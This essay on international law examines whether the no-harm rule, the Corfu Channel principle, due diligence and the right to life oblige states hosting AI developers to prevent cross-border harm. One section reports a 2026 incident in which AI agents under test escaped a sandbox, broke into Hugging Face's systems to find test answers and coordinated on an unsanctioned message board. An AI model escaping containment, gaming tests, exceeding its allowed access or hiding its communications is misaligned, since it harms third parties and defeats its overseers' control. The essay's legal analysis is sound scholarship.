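# State duties to prevent cross-border harm from AI: the no-harm rule and due diligence

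## The duty not to let one's territory harm other states

A handful of states host the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but those systems affect every country. Lawyers asking what a host state owes other states have therefore turned to an older body of law on cross-border harm. Its central rule, the no-harm rule, requires a state to take care to prevent activities on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction, from causing significant harm to other states. The rule is part of customary international law and is not set out in any single treaty that binds every state. Customary law is unwritten and binds all states. It forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it.

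*Pollution* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) describes a conflict between two entitlements that come with sovereignty. A government is entitled to decide which industries to permit at home, and the neighbouring government is entitled to territory free of serious damage from them. Two decisions of the 1940s supplied most of the law for resolving this conflict.

### Trail Smelter

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, a private firm, smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. Sulphur dioxide from its stacks drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. Under a 1935 treaty, Canada paid $350,000 for all damage before 1932, and the two governments sent the dispute over later damage to three arbitrators. Their decisions of 1938 and 1941 appear in UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), part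 of the United Nations' collection of arbitral awards.

The arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. They awarded nothing to merchants whose customers had grown poorer, because they considered such losses too indirect. The harder question was whether the smelter had to change how it operated. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, so they relied on United States Supreme Court decisions in similar suits between American states and in Georgia's complaint against two copper smelters in Tennessee. From those cases they drew the rule that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

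After three years of study with balloons, aircraft and gas recorders, the tribunal set operating limits much like those in a modern factory permit. It capped the smelter's hourly sulphur emissions at levels that varied with the season, wind and air turbulence. If a recorder between Trail and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them if the air was too still. The award also provided for an indemnity for any later damage, even if the smelter had kept to every limit, and for up to $7,500 a year towards American investigations in years when damage occurred. Both payments depended on further arrangements between the governments.

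The award has weaknesses as a precedent. Canada had agreed by treaty to take responsibility for the smelter, and according to the text in UNRIAA it never questioned the general principle, so the arbitrators did not have to settle a contested point of law. Their rule also covers only fumes. Governments broadened it at the 1972 Stockholm environment conference, where they declared a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas that belong to no state.

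### Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Britain brought the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, arguing mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The judges found the proof too weak for so grave a charge, and no court has established who laid the mines. The International Court of Justice (1949) nevertheless held Albania responsible in *The Corfu Channel Case*.

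The reasoning depended on what Albania knew. The judges held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew or ought to have known of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But exclusive control keeps outsiders away from the evidence, so the victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

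Some of that evidence came from Albania's own conduct. It had watched the strait closely since May 1946 and had even fired towards British cruisers. When the Royal Navy swept the minefield that November, Albania protested strongly against the sweeping but did not complain about the mines or open an inquiry. The rest of the evidence concerned whether lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelaying. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken between two and two and a half hours. When the experts ran a test on a moonless night with a low, blacked-out motor ship, people at one of the Albanian lookout posts both saw and heard it. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

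The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the British ships about the mines. The judges were willing to assume that the mines had been laid only the night before, too late for a general notice to shipping. But a lookout reported the British squadron at about 13.00, almost two hours before the *Saumarez* struck a mine, and Albanian officials did nothing in that time. The Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and the freedom of maritime communication. It also relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate another state's rights, which is now known as the Corfu Channel principle. Albania owed compensation, but the Court left the amount to later proceedings; Britain had asked for £875,000. Albania's counsel had conceded that his government would have been responsible if it had known about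 the mines in time to warn. As at Trail, the defendant mainly disputed the facts rather than the principle.

### Knowledge and risk

Lawyers often cite the two cases together, but they support different duties. The Corfu Channel principle applies when a state knows that someone is using its territory for an act that violates another state's rights, such as an armed group preparing a raid across the border. The no-harm rule applies to activities that may be entirely lawful, as smelting was, and the duty arises from the risk of significant harm. A government that licenses a dam upstream of a neighbour's city therefore has a duty under the no-harm rule, even if it is confident that the dam will hold.

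How much a state must know is less settled than the word "knowingly" suggests. Constructive knowledge means what a state should have known, whether or not it did. In 1949 the Court found that Albania actually knew, so it did not need to rely on constructive knowledge, although its phrase "ought to have known" left room for it. Mario Oyarzábal sits on the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), he argues that the law has long expected a good government to look for risks as well as respond to notice of them, and that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know.

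The Commission debated this point decades ago. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts that in 1989 the Commission's rapporteur, Julio Barboza, proposed duties only for a state that "knew or had means of knowing" of a risky activity on its territory. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary. Many developing countries objected, with the gas disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in mind. They argued that a host government may have neither real control over a plant run by a multinational, such as the American-owned one at Bhopal, nor the means to find out how dangerous it is. The objection is serious, but it is weaker for a rich state with the expertise to inspect what its own companies do.

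### Due diligence as a duty of conduct

Neither duty requires a state to guarantee that no harm will occur. The standard of care is due diligence, which means reasonable effort in the circumstances. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the idea to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. The subject has involved private enterprise from the beginning. In the best known of these disputes, arbitrators in 1872 ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million over Confederate warships, including the *Alabama*, which a private British yard had built.

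The leading modern statement of this duty is the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills*. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river on its border with Argentina, and Argentina sued under the treaty governing the river. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before issuing the permits. It also found that Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river in breach of the treaty, and it refused to order the mill's removal. A state can therefore break its procedural duties even when nobody has proved any harm.

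The Court said that diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with a certain vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. If a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse effect across a border, general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before work begins, and the state must monitor the effects for as long as the project runs. The Court left the contents of the assessment to each state's domestic law, so a thin assessment may be hard to challenge.

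In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that due diligence requires stricter care for riskier activities, and that measures once sufficient may become insufficient as science and technology advance. The standard also depends on how far a state could foresee the harm and how much control it had over the activity. A poor state with few inspectors may be able to do less, and Oyarzábal wants the Commission to take capacity into account without making the standard wholly relative. In its own commentary on hazardous activities, the Commission allows for differences in wealth but does not accept poverty as a complete excuse.

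### The ILC prevention articles

That commentary accompanies the fullest written version of the no-harm rule, the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the ILC prevention articles). The General Assembly took note of the articles, but they are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary law. Some of their procedural detail may go beyond it.

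The scope clause, Article 1, sets three conditions that recur in later arguments. The activity must be one that international law does not prohibit, it must risk causing significant transboundary harm, and the harm must come through the activity's "physical consequences". The drafters added the last condition to exclude economic injuries, such as the effect of one country's monetary policy on another. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, a lower threshold than the arbitrators set in Trail Smelter.

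Article 2 defines risk by combining the probability of an accident with the severity of its effects. It covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The articles therefore apply to a nuclear plant with an excellent safety record, because an accident there could be catastrophic, but not to an activity with a small chance of minor damage.

The central duty is to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or, at any event, to minimise the risk of it. The procedural duties give it content:

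- The state must require prior authorisation for any activity within the articles' scope, including activities already under way, and for major changes to them.
- It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm.
- If the assessment shows a risk, it must notify the states likely to be affected, pass on the technical information and, ordinarily, wait up to six months for their response before deciding.
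- It must consult those states, if they ask, in search of a solution that balances the interests on both sides equitably.

These duties do not give neighbouring states a veto. As Criddle and Fox-Decent explain, if consultations fail, the state where the activity takes place may decide how to proceed, but it must take the other states' interests into account. Article 14 also lets a state withhold information vital to its national security, or to the protection of industrial secrets or intellectual property, though it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. Nearly all the important facts about the AI industry are commercially or militarily sensitive, so this exception could remove much of the duty to inform.

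The drafting history shows how cautious states were. Pemmaraju reports that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, proposed that failure to take the procedural steps should not in itself give the affected state a right of action. Barboza dropped that sentence but would still have allowed redress only where harm followed from the failure. In 1996, the Commission's members also considered that damage to the global commons, meaning areas such as the high seas that belong to no state, did not readily fit a scheme built around injury to particular countries.

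### The climate opinion of 2025

The International Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty with climate change, since every state both contributes to the harm and suffers it. In a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the General Assembly, the Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the climate system. It also held that the threat is grave enough to make the standard of due diligence "stringent". The measures required of each state still depend on its capabilities and on the available science.

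Two parts of the opinion apply well beyond disputes between neighbouring states. The Court held that a state may breach its duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. The breach is the state's own failure to act, so nobody has to show that the companies acted on its behalf. The Court also rejected the number of contributors as a defence, since scientists can estimate each state's share of total emissions. A state seeking compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its injury. The Court considered this harder than for local pollution, but not impossible.

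Advisory opinions do not bind states, though IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* credits this one with significant legal and moral authority. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution endorsing it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (UN Geneva, *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*, 2026). The resolution does not bind states either. It matters more as evidence of custom, because it affirms what states believe the law requires of them (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026).

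IISD lists eight states that voted against the resolution: Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The US vote matters here because several of the leading AI developers are based there. In *UN* (2026), the campaign group Climate Rights International welcomed the resolution but complained that its follow-up mechanism rules out any assessment of whether states comply.

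The International Law Commission has taken up due diligence as a separate topic, with Penelope Ridings of New Zealand as rapporteur since 2025. It had produced no text by the end of May 2026, when its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) listed one introductory report and nothing from the drafting committee. When the Commission's members debated that report in July, Oyarzábal urged that the next report be more prescriptive and warned against using environmental law, where practice is most extensive, as a template for every other field. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the Court has allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept due diligence as a standard that attaches to particular obligations.

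## Arguments that existing law already binds states hosting AI developers

Lawyers who think that host states already have a legal duty to control AI developers make two arguments. The first applies the no-harm rule and the Corfu Channel principle directly to AI. The second starts from the human right to life and extends it to uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm.

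### Customary law

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, make the argument from customary law in detail. They wrote the chapter in 2021 for a handbook on warfare and AI, but it also covers civilian uses. They argue that international obligations are technology-neutral, so a rule framed in general terms applies to tools that come into use later. The International Court of Justice took this approach to nuclear weapons in 1996, and the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed that international law governs autonomous weapons. On their view, the general rules apply to AI without a special rule, and anyone who wants to exempt AI has to explain why.

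Coco and Dias treat due diligence as a standard of conduct found in what they call a "patchwork" of separate obligations, not as a duty in its own right. They therefore do not need to settle whether a general duty not to harm other states exists, the question Ridings raised. But a claimant must then choose a particular rule and satisfy its conditions.

A private company's act can engage the Corfu Channel principle. Coco and Dias mention the firm Cambridge Analytica, whose software extracted confidential information about people in several countries, and foreign actors who used social media recommendation algorithms to spread falsehoods about elections and COVID-19 treatments.

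Knowledge is the difficult condition because neither a government nor a developer can predict everything an AI system will do. Coco and Dias argue that AI's tendency to fail in situations outside its training is well documented, so a government that allows such a use has constructive knowledge of the harm that follows. In their hypothetical, companies in state A use facial recognition software on ethnic groups in state B that the software was not trained on. If state A allows this, it should have known that the software could undermine the rights of state B and its nationals.

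The example is persuasive because an inspector could compare the training data with the people in front of the camera. It is less helpful for general-purpose models, which have no obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar uses. A government may know that such a model will sometimes fail without knowing where or whom the failure will harm, and a court might not accept that general awareness as knowledge of a particular act.

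The no-harm rule avoids part of this difficulty, because a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it. Coco and Dias rely on the commentary to the ILC prevention articles, under which states are expected to keep up with scientific and technological change and must take greater care as the possible harm grows. They conclude that where AI controls the power systems of a nuclear facility, even the slightest chance of malfunction requires the utmost care. The same reasoning would apply to any AI system that carried a small chance of disaster abroad, whatever its developer intended.

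Coco and Dias also argue that the no-harm rule has never been only about the environment. Early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and Quentin-Baxter said in 1983 that he did not intend to confine the subject to ecological questions. They cite as precedents two treaties that apply the same idea to signals. One requires states to stop electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications in other countries, and the other, from 1936, requires them to keep incitement to war off their broadcasts. Coco and Dias therefore think a state might break the no-harm rule by tolerating an AI-enabled disinformation campaign against a foreign population. In both precedents, however, the states concerned wrote a treaty to create the duty.

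On their account, a state breaches the Corfu Channel principle only once the wrongful act has happened, and the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. That would make the no-harm rule nearly useless against a catastrophe. It also fits poorly with *Pulp Mills*, where Uruguay breached procedural duties although no pollution was proved. It fits even less well with the 2025 climate opinion, under which a state that fails to take measures in proportion to the risk may commit a wrongful act whether or not harm follows.

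The climate opinion also supports the customary law argument in other ways. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads it as requiring states to do their utmost under customary law as well as under treaties. JURIST's *UN court affirms states obligations to act against climate change* notes that countries outside every climate treaty still owe the customary duties. This matters for AI because there are few AI treaties to join. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have also issued climate opinions, and according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), all three courts require states to curb the emissions of corporations under their control. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a host state must regulate a private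 AI laboratory, although none of the three opinions deals with AI.

Talita Dias has since extended the argument to AI agents, systems that pursue goals without continuous human oversight and can, for instance, write and run their own code. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* (2025), Dias writes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow agents to be developed and deployed in their territory. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse by governments or criminals, and it would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as other states. The post is based on a longer policy brief from the Partnership on AI, the non-profit where Dias works. That brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance* (2025), is more definite, and its key points list preventing cross-border harm among the things governments must already do.

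The claim that existing law already binds these states is only arguable, at least for malfunctions. Using an agent to attack a foreign hospital is the kind of wrongful act that the Corfu Channel principle requires. But when an agent damages the hospital's systems through an unintended error, it is hard to say who violated the other state's rights, so the argument has to rest on the no-harm rule alone. Dias also acknowledges that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, whereas an agent's behaviour may not be foreseeable.

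### The precautionary principle

Coco and Dias make their strongest claim about unpredictability under human rights law, arguing that a state cannot use it as an excuse for inaction. They reason that governments already know AI behaves unpredictably and are therefore on notice of the likely harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend human rights law to the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, though they do not argue that extinction is likely. Scientists disagree about whether the danger exists at all, and a government could cite that disagreement as a reason to wait.

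Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, a source of law distinct from treaties and custom, and that it covers any uncertain threat to human existence. The principle's most influential statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, provides that where the damage could be grave or permanent, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". The declaration refers only to environmental degradation. But Druzin and colleagues point out that states later wrote precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, that World Trade Organization rules allow provisional health measures when the evidence is incomplete, and that the European Union's courts apply the principle to public health and consumer safety.

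International tribunals have been more hesitant. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body considered that precaution still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. Scholars disagree too. Arie Trouwborst thinks that precaution does oblige states to act, but he confines it to the environment. The lawyer José Jaime Villalobos is leading a book that compares several international regimes in search of general principles for governing AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For now, the claim that precaution is a general principle that covers AI is an argument about where the law is heading.

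Druzin and colleagues have firmer support in the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion on states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. The Chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution customary law, but it held that a sponsoring state's duty of due diligence includes precaution. The duty applies when the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that disregards those indications breaches it. The Law of the Sea Tribunal linked precaution and due diligence again in its 2024 climate opinion. If due diligence also includes precaution outside the law of the sea, then precaution is part of the care that a state already owes under the no-harm rule or human rights law, whether or not it is a principle in its own right.

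Even then, precaution may permit a government to act without requiring it to. The international law scholar James Crawford described precautionary regulation as "justified" when the evidence about a risk is unclear, and governments have often used the principle to defend their health rules against trade complaints. That would help a state that had restricted risky AI products, but it would not require other states to restrict them. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration uses mandatory language, and they cite the judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who thought precaution "potentially" an obligation to act. The declaration's wording supports them only in part, because it rules out one excuse for delay but does not specify what a government must do.

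A different objection, on policy grounds, comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse governments because it can forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. John McGinnis has drawn on the book to oppose AI regulation, arguing that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which calls for a large margin of safety at the lowest cost.

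The reply prevents opponents of regulation from relying on Sunstein, but he was describing sensible policy, which is not necessarily a legal duty. The trade-off also remains within human rights law. A UNESCO recommendation that Druzin and colleagues cite encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance against outbreaks of disease, so a government could invoke the same right to defend light regulation.

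### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues combine precaution with the right to life partly because human rights bodies can already hear complaints. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, and in the main regional conventions. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, notes that states may not suspend it even in war or a public emergency. In its negative form, the right forbids a state to take life arbitrarily, which would govern a military AI programme but not a private laboratory. The argument therefore depends on a positive obligation to protect people from harm by others.

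This obligation applies even when no person is to blame for the threat. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, and the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, includes disease and environmental degradation among the threats that states must address. Druzin and colleagues see no reason to treat an AI system beyond human control differently.

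It is harder to say how certain the threat must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. Few claims about future AI would pass that test. The Human Rights Committee set a lower threshold in General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life. States must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and they may violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorsed a precautionary approach, though in discussing the environment and climate change.

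Druzin and colleagues extend that approach to AI by relying on the principle that rights must be effective in practice. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, compared a state that ignores the causes of a threat to someone who closes the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues also cite European judgments that required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, before any accident. Engineers understood these hazards, however, and the Committee has been careful with more distant ones. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered rising seas that threatened Torres Strait islanders within ten to fifteen years. The majority found breaches of other rights but not of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

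According to a 2023 argument based on General Comment 36, the United States may be in breach of the Covenant. The main evidence was the White House's update that year to the national AI research plan, which listed among the long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The argument was that a government that has written this can hardly call the threat unforeseeable, and that it is well able to set up a licensing system. The plan does help to show awareness of the risk, but it mentions the risk only as a possibility, and the government could reply that a possibility does not amount to a reasonably foreseeable threat.

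More fundamentally, the United States also rejects the view in General Comment 36 that a state must protect people abroad from activities within its territory, including those of companies based there, if the effect on their lives is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American governments have long maintained that a person must meet both conditions. They have also contested the Committee's views on harm by private actors. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind the parties.

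Regional courts disagree about whether states owe duties to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. It went further in its 2025 climate opinion. In a passage quoted by Climate Rights International, the court said states must act once they know, or should know, that private conduct could do grave and permanent harm "within or outside their territory", even if they are not certain that it will. That is close to the rule Druzin and colleagues need for their argument, but the opinion is advisory and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend states' duties to people abroad harmed by their greenhouse gas emissions.

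The dispute over whether a state's duty to protect life extends to people abroad matters much less for extinction than for harm that falls only on other countries, such as an AI-assisted attack on a foreign power grid. An AI system that threatened everyone would also threaten people inside the host state, which indisputably owes them that duty. Under the American position, people abroad would have no claim, but the host state would still have a reason to regulate.

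Druzin and colleagues take the content of the obligation, if it applies, from the European Court's decisions on dangerous activities. Under those decisions, the state must continuously assess the risks and adopt laws governing the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, though it keeps some freedom to choose the means.

They would like to go further and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm, which would in effect require developers to prove that their products are safe. They admit that this version of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. A state or an individual bringing a claim would therefore still have to produce evidence of the risk. The duty to license still stands,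 because *Pulp Mills* concerned proof between two governments in court, and a government can require license applicants to prove safety under its own law.

### Who could bring a claim

The customary duties and the right to life cover different harms. Election interference or data theft could engage the Corfu Channel principle without endangering anyone's life. The right to life applies only when there is a foreseeable threat to people, but the threat need not cross a border.

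States owe these customary duties to one another, so a company or person harmed abroad would normally depend on their own government to bring a claim. The chapter *State Responsibility* explains that an injured state must be specifically affected, for example because the wrongful act took place on its territory or against its citizens. A country would easily qualify if an AI agent disabled its hospitals. A risk to the whole world does not specifically affect any one state, but Durham University's *State Obligations in Relation to Climate Change* (2025) describes the duty to prevent climate harm as *erga omnes*, meaning that states owe it to the international community as a whole. If the duty to prevent harm from AI were also owed this way, any state could demand that a host state comply.

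Finding a court would be harder, because the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both sides and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Just Security mentions countermeasures such as sanctions, which few countries could afford to impose on the largest host states, and action by the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion without a host state's consent, as it did on climate change.

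Individuals can bring complaints under the Covenant only against states that have accepted its Optional Protocol, and the United States has not. It has agreed to let other states complain about it to the Human Rights Committee, but the Committee can only make recommendations. The UN Human Rights Council cannot bind states either, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* pointed out in reporting Volker Türk's call. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is more exposed to legal challenge, because people within its jurisdiction can take it to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding.

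## Doubts about whether the duty reaches AI

Sceptics argue that states accept duties of care one field at a time, and that too little state practice supports a duty covering everything. Few of them question the decisions in Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel. *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?*, a 2024 post on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, makes the sceptics' case at length. It criticises the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 academic study of cyber law initiated by a NATO-linked centre, and *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021), which bases a similar argument about cyber operations on the Corfu Channel principle and the no-harm rule.

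The critique starts with the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. The case concerned ships' right to pass through a strait, and the Court stated the wider obligation in a single phrase that it never developed. That phrase covers what a state "knowingly" allows and does not mention prevention. In its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the Court expressly declined to set a general rule for all duties to prevent, because their content varies from one instrument to another. A universal duty would also make it hard to explain why states negotiate specific duties and rely on them in court.

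The post also warns that a general duty might make a state answerable for a banking collapse, an epidemic, a foreign-language broadcast or a flight of refugees. Such a duty might require the United States to prevent ChatGPT or voice-cloning software from harming other states' rights. The post adds that any lapse would entitle the injured state to take countermeasures (retaliatory steps that would otherwise be unlawful), and that disputes could escalate.

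Even if states have a general duty to prevent cross-border harm, applying it to AI raises further difficulties. Much of the harm is to data, money or elections. Governments may be unable to foresee it, several countries may contribute to it, and the gravest harm has not happened yet.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could attack computer systems, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards for it. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test. They escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*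 (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to some credentials and a limited amount of internal data, but no tampering with public models or datasets. The company informed law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

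Both companies are American, and neither company's July statement gives the location of the affected servers. The break-in may have been purely domestic, in which case the United States owed no other country anything under the no-harm rule. Suppose instead that the victim company and all its servers had been in France. Whether the United States, as the host state, would have breached a duty to France depends on each of the points lawyers dispute.

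### Does the duty cover every activity?

Cyberspace offers the best evidence because many governments have published their views on it. According to a post on EJIL: Talk!, thirteen states had made statements by May 2024 that arguably support a binding duty of diligence over cyber operations from their territory. All but Costa Rica are European, and they include France, Germany and the Netherlands. The African Union, which has 55 members, has adopted a common position that the post counts as support. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States do not accept that a general duty already binds states in cyberspace. Australia, Canada and China have used language that fits a voluntary norm.

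*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that governments still disagree about the duty's legal status, what conduct it requires, what a state must know and how serious the harm must be for the duty to apply. The text they do agree on is a 2015 UN norm against knowingly allowing internationally wrongful acts that use information technology, but they described that norm as voluntary.

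For AI, which states doubt the duty matters more than how many do, because the United States, China and the United Kingdom host most of the leading developers and none of them is among the supporters. In 2021 the United States stated that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show a general obligation. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming can also claim exemption from it. In the French version of the Hugging Face case, the claimant's published view would support the claim and the defendant's would contradict it.

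The sceptics' argument from consequences is weaker. Most of their examples involve harm without any violation of a right. A banking collapse may impoverish a neighbouring country, but no state has a legal right to another's solvency, so the Corfu Channel principle would not apply. A duty of reasonable effort also would not make a government answerable for every fraud committed with a chatbot. Specific treaties can coexist with a general rule. After Trail Smelter, states negotiated detailed agreements on air pollution without giving up the rule behind that decision.

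Powerful host states may not be able to define customary law alone. The practice of "specially affected" states carries particular weight, and in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) considers which states qualify in the case of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space). Sulyok argues that the term must include countries that would suffer the effects as well as those able to use the technology, following a point Judge Christopher Weeramantry made about nuclear weapons. On Sulyok's view, the practice of states exposed to AI attacks counts too.

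The International Law Commission could do much to settle the question, but its members are cautious. Oyarzábal wants to compare fields of law to establish which elements of diligence belong to general law. He notes that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of jurists, ended its work on the subject because it lacked a workable method, and he accepts that the Commission may find no general rule. Governments could provide more direct evidence. If a state harmed by a foreign AI system complained of a breach of law, and the host state responded in legal terms, the exchange would be state practice on AI.

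### Harm to data, money and elections

The ILC prevention articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so a sceptic can accept the no-harm rule for every industry and still exclude most AI harm. In the French version, the agents copied private code and credentials, and the victim had to rebuild some of its computers. That loss is real, but it hardly resembles sulphur damage to crops, and a court might not consider it significant.

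Coco and Dias reply that the customary rule is wider than the articles. The drafting history supports their view, because the Commission adopted the physical test largely to keep its project manageable. A limit chosen for convenience does not show that custom has the same limit. Quentin-Baxter's remark that the subject was not confined to ecology is less useful, since an activity can have physical effects without being ecological. Coco and Dias's older examples of hostile propaganda and radio interference are more relevant, although both rest on treaties.

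Recent practice gives some support to the view that the duty covers more than physical or environmental harm. Denmark's position on cyber operations refers to significant harm to another state's "legally protected interests" and does not mention physical effects. Oyarzábal reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a duty that goes beyond purely environmental harm. But EJIL: Talk! points out that only Costa Rica and Norway have based due diligence in cyberspace on the rule against transboundary harm. The other states that support such a duty rely on Corfu Channel.

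The Corfu Channel principle requires an act contrary to another state's rights, but not physical damage. Interfering with a vote count would probably qualify, since choosing a government is a matter for each state alone. It is less clear which of a state's rights a private company's software would violate by copying another private company's files. The International Law Commission's rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, told the Council of Europe's legal advisers in September 2025 that the climate opinions had not settled which rights can trigger such a duty. A ruling on a cyberattack with purely digital effects would clarify much more than another pollution case would.

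### What a government could have known

Sceptics can also draw on Dias's concession about foreseeability. If the engineers who build a model cannot predict what it will do, it seems unfair to expect a ministry to do so.

The cyber norm sets a demanding test for knowledge. A 2021 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which UNIDIR summarises, treats a state as having knowledge when it is aware of a wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith. States need not monitor everything on their networks. In the French version, the United States would probably meet the norm easily, because the intrusion was over by 13 July and OpenAI did not link its models to it until 20 July. The *Tallinn Manual* would not help France either, because it recognises a duty to stop harmful operations but no general duty to take preventive measures against them.

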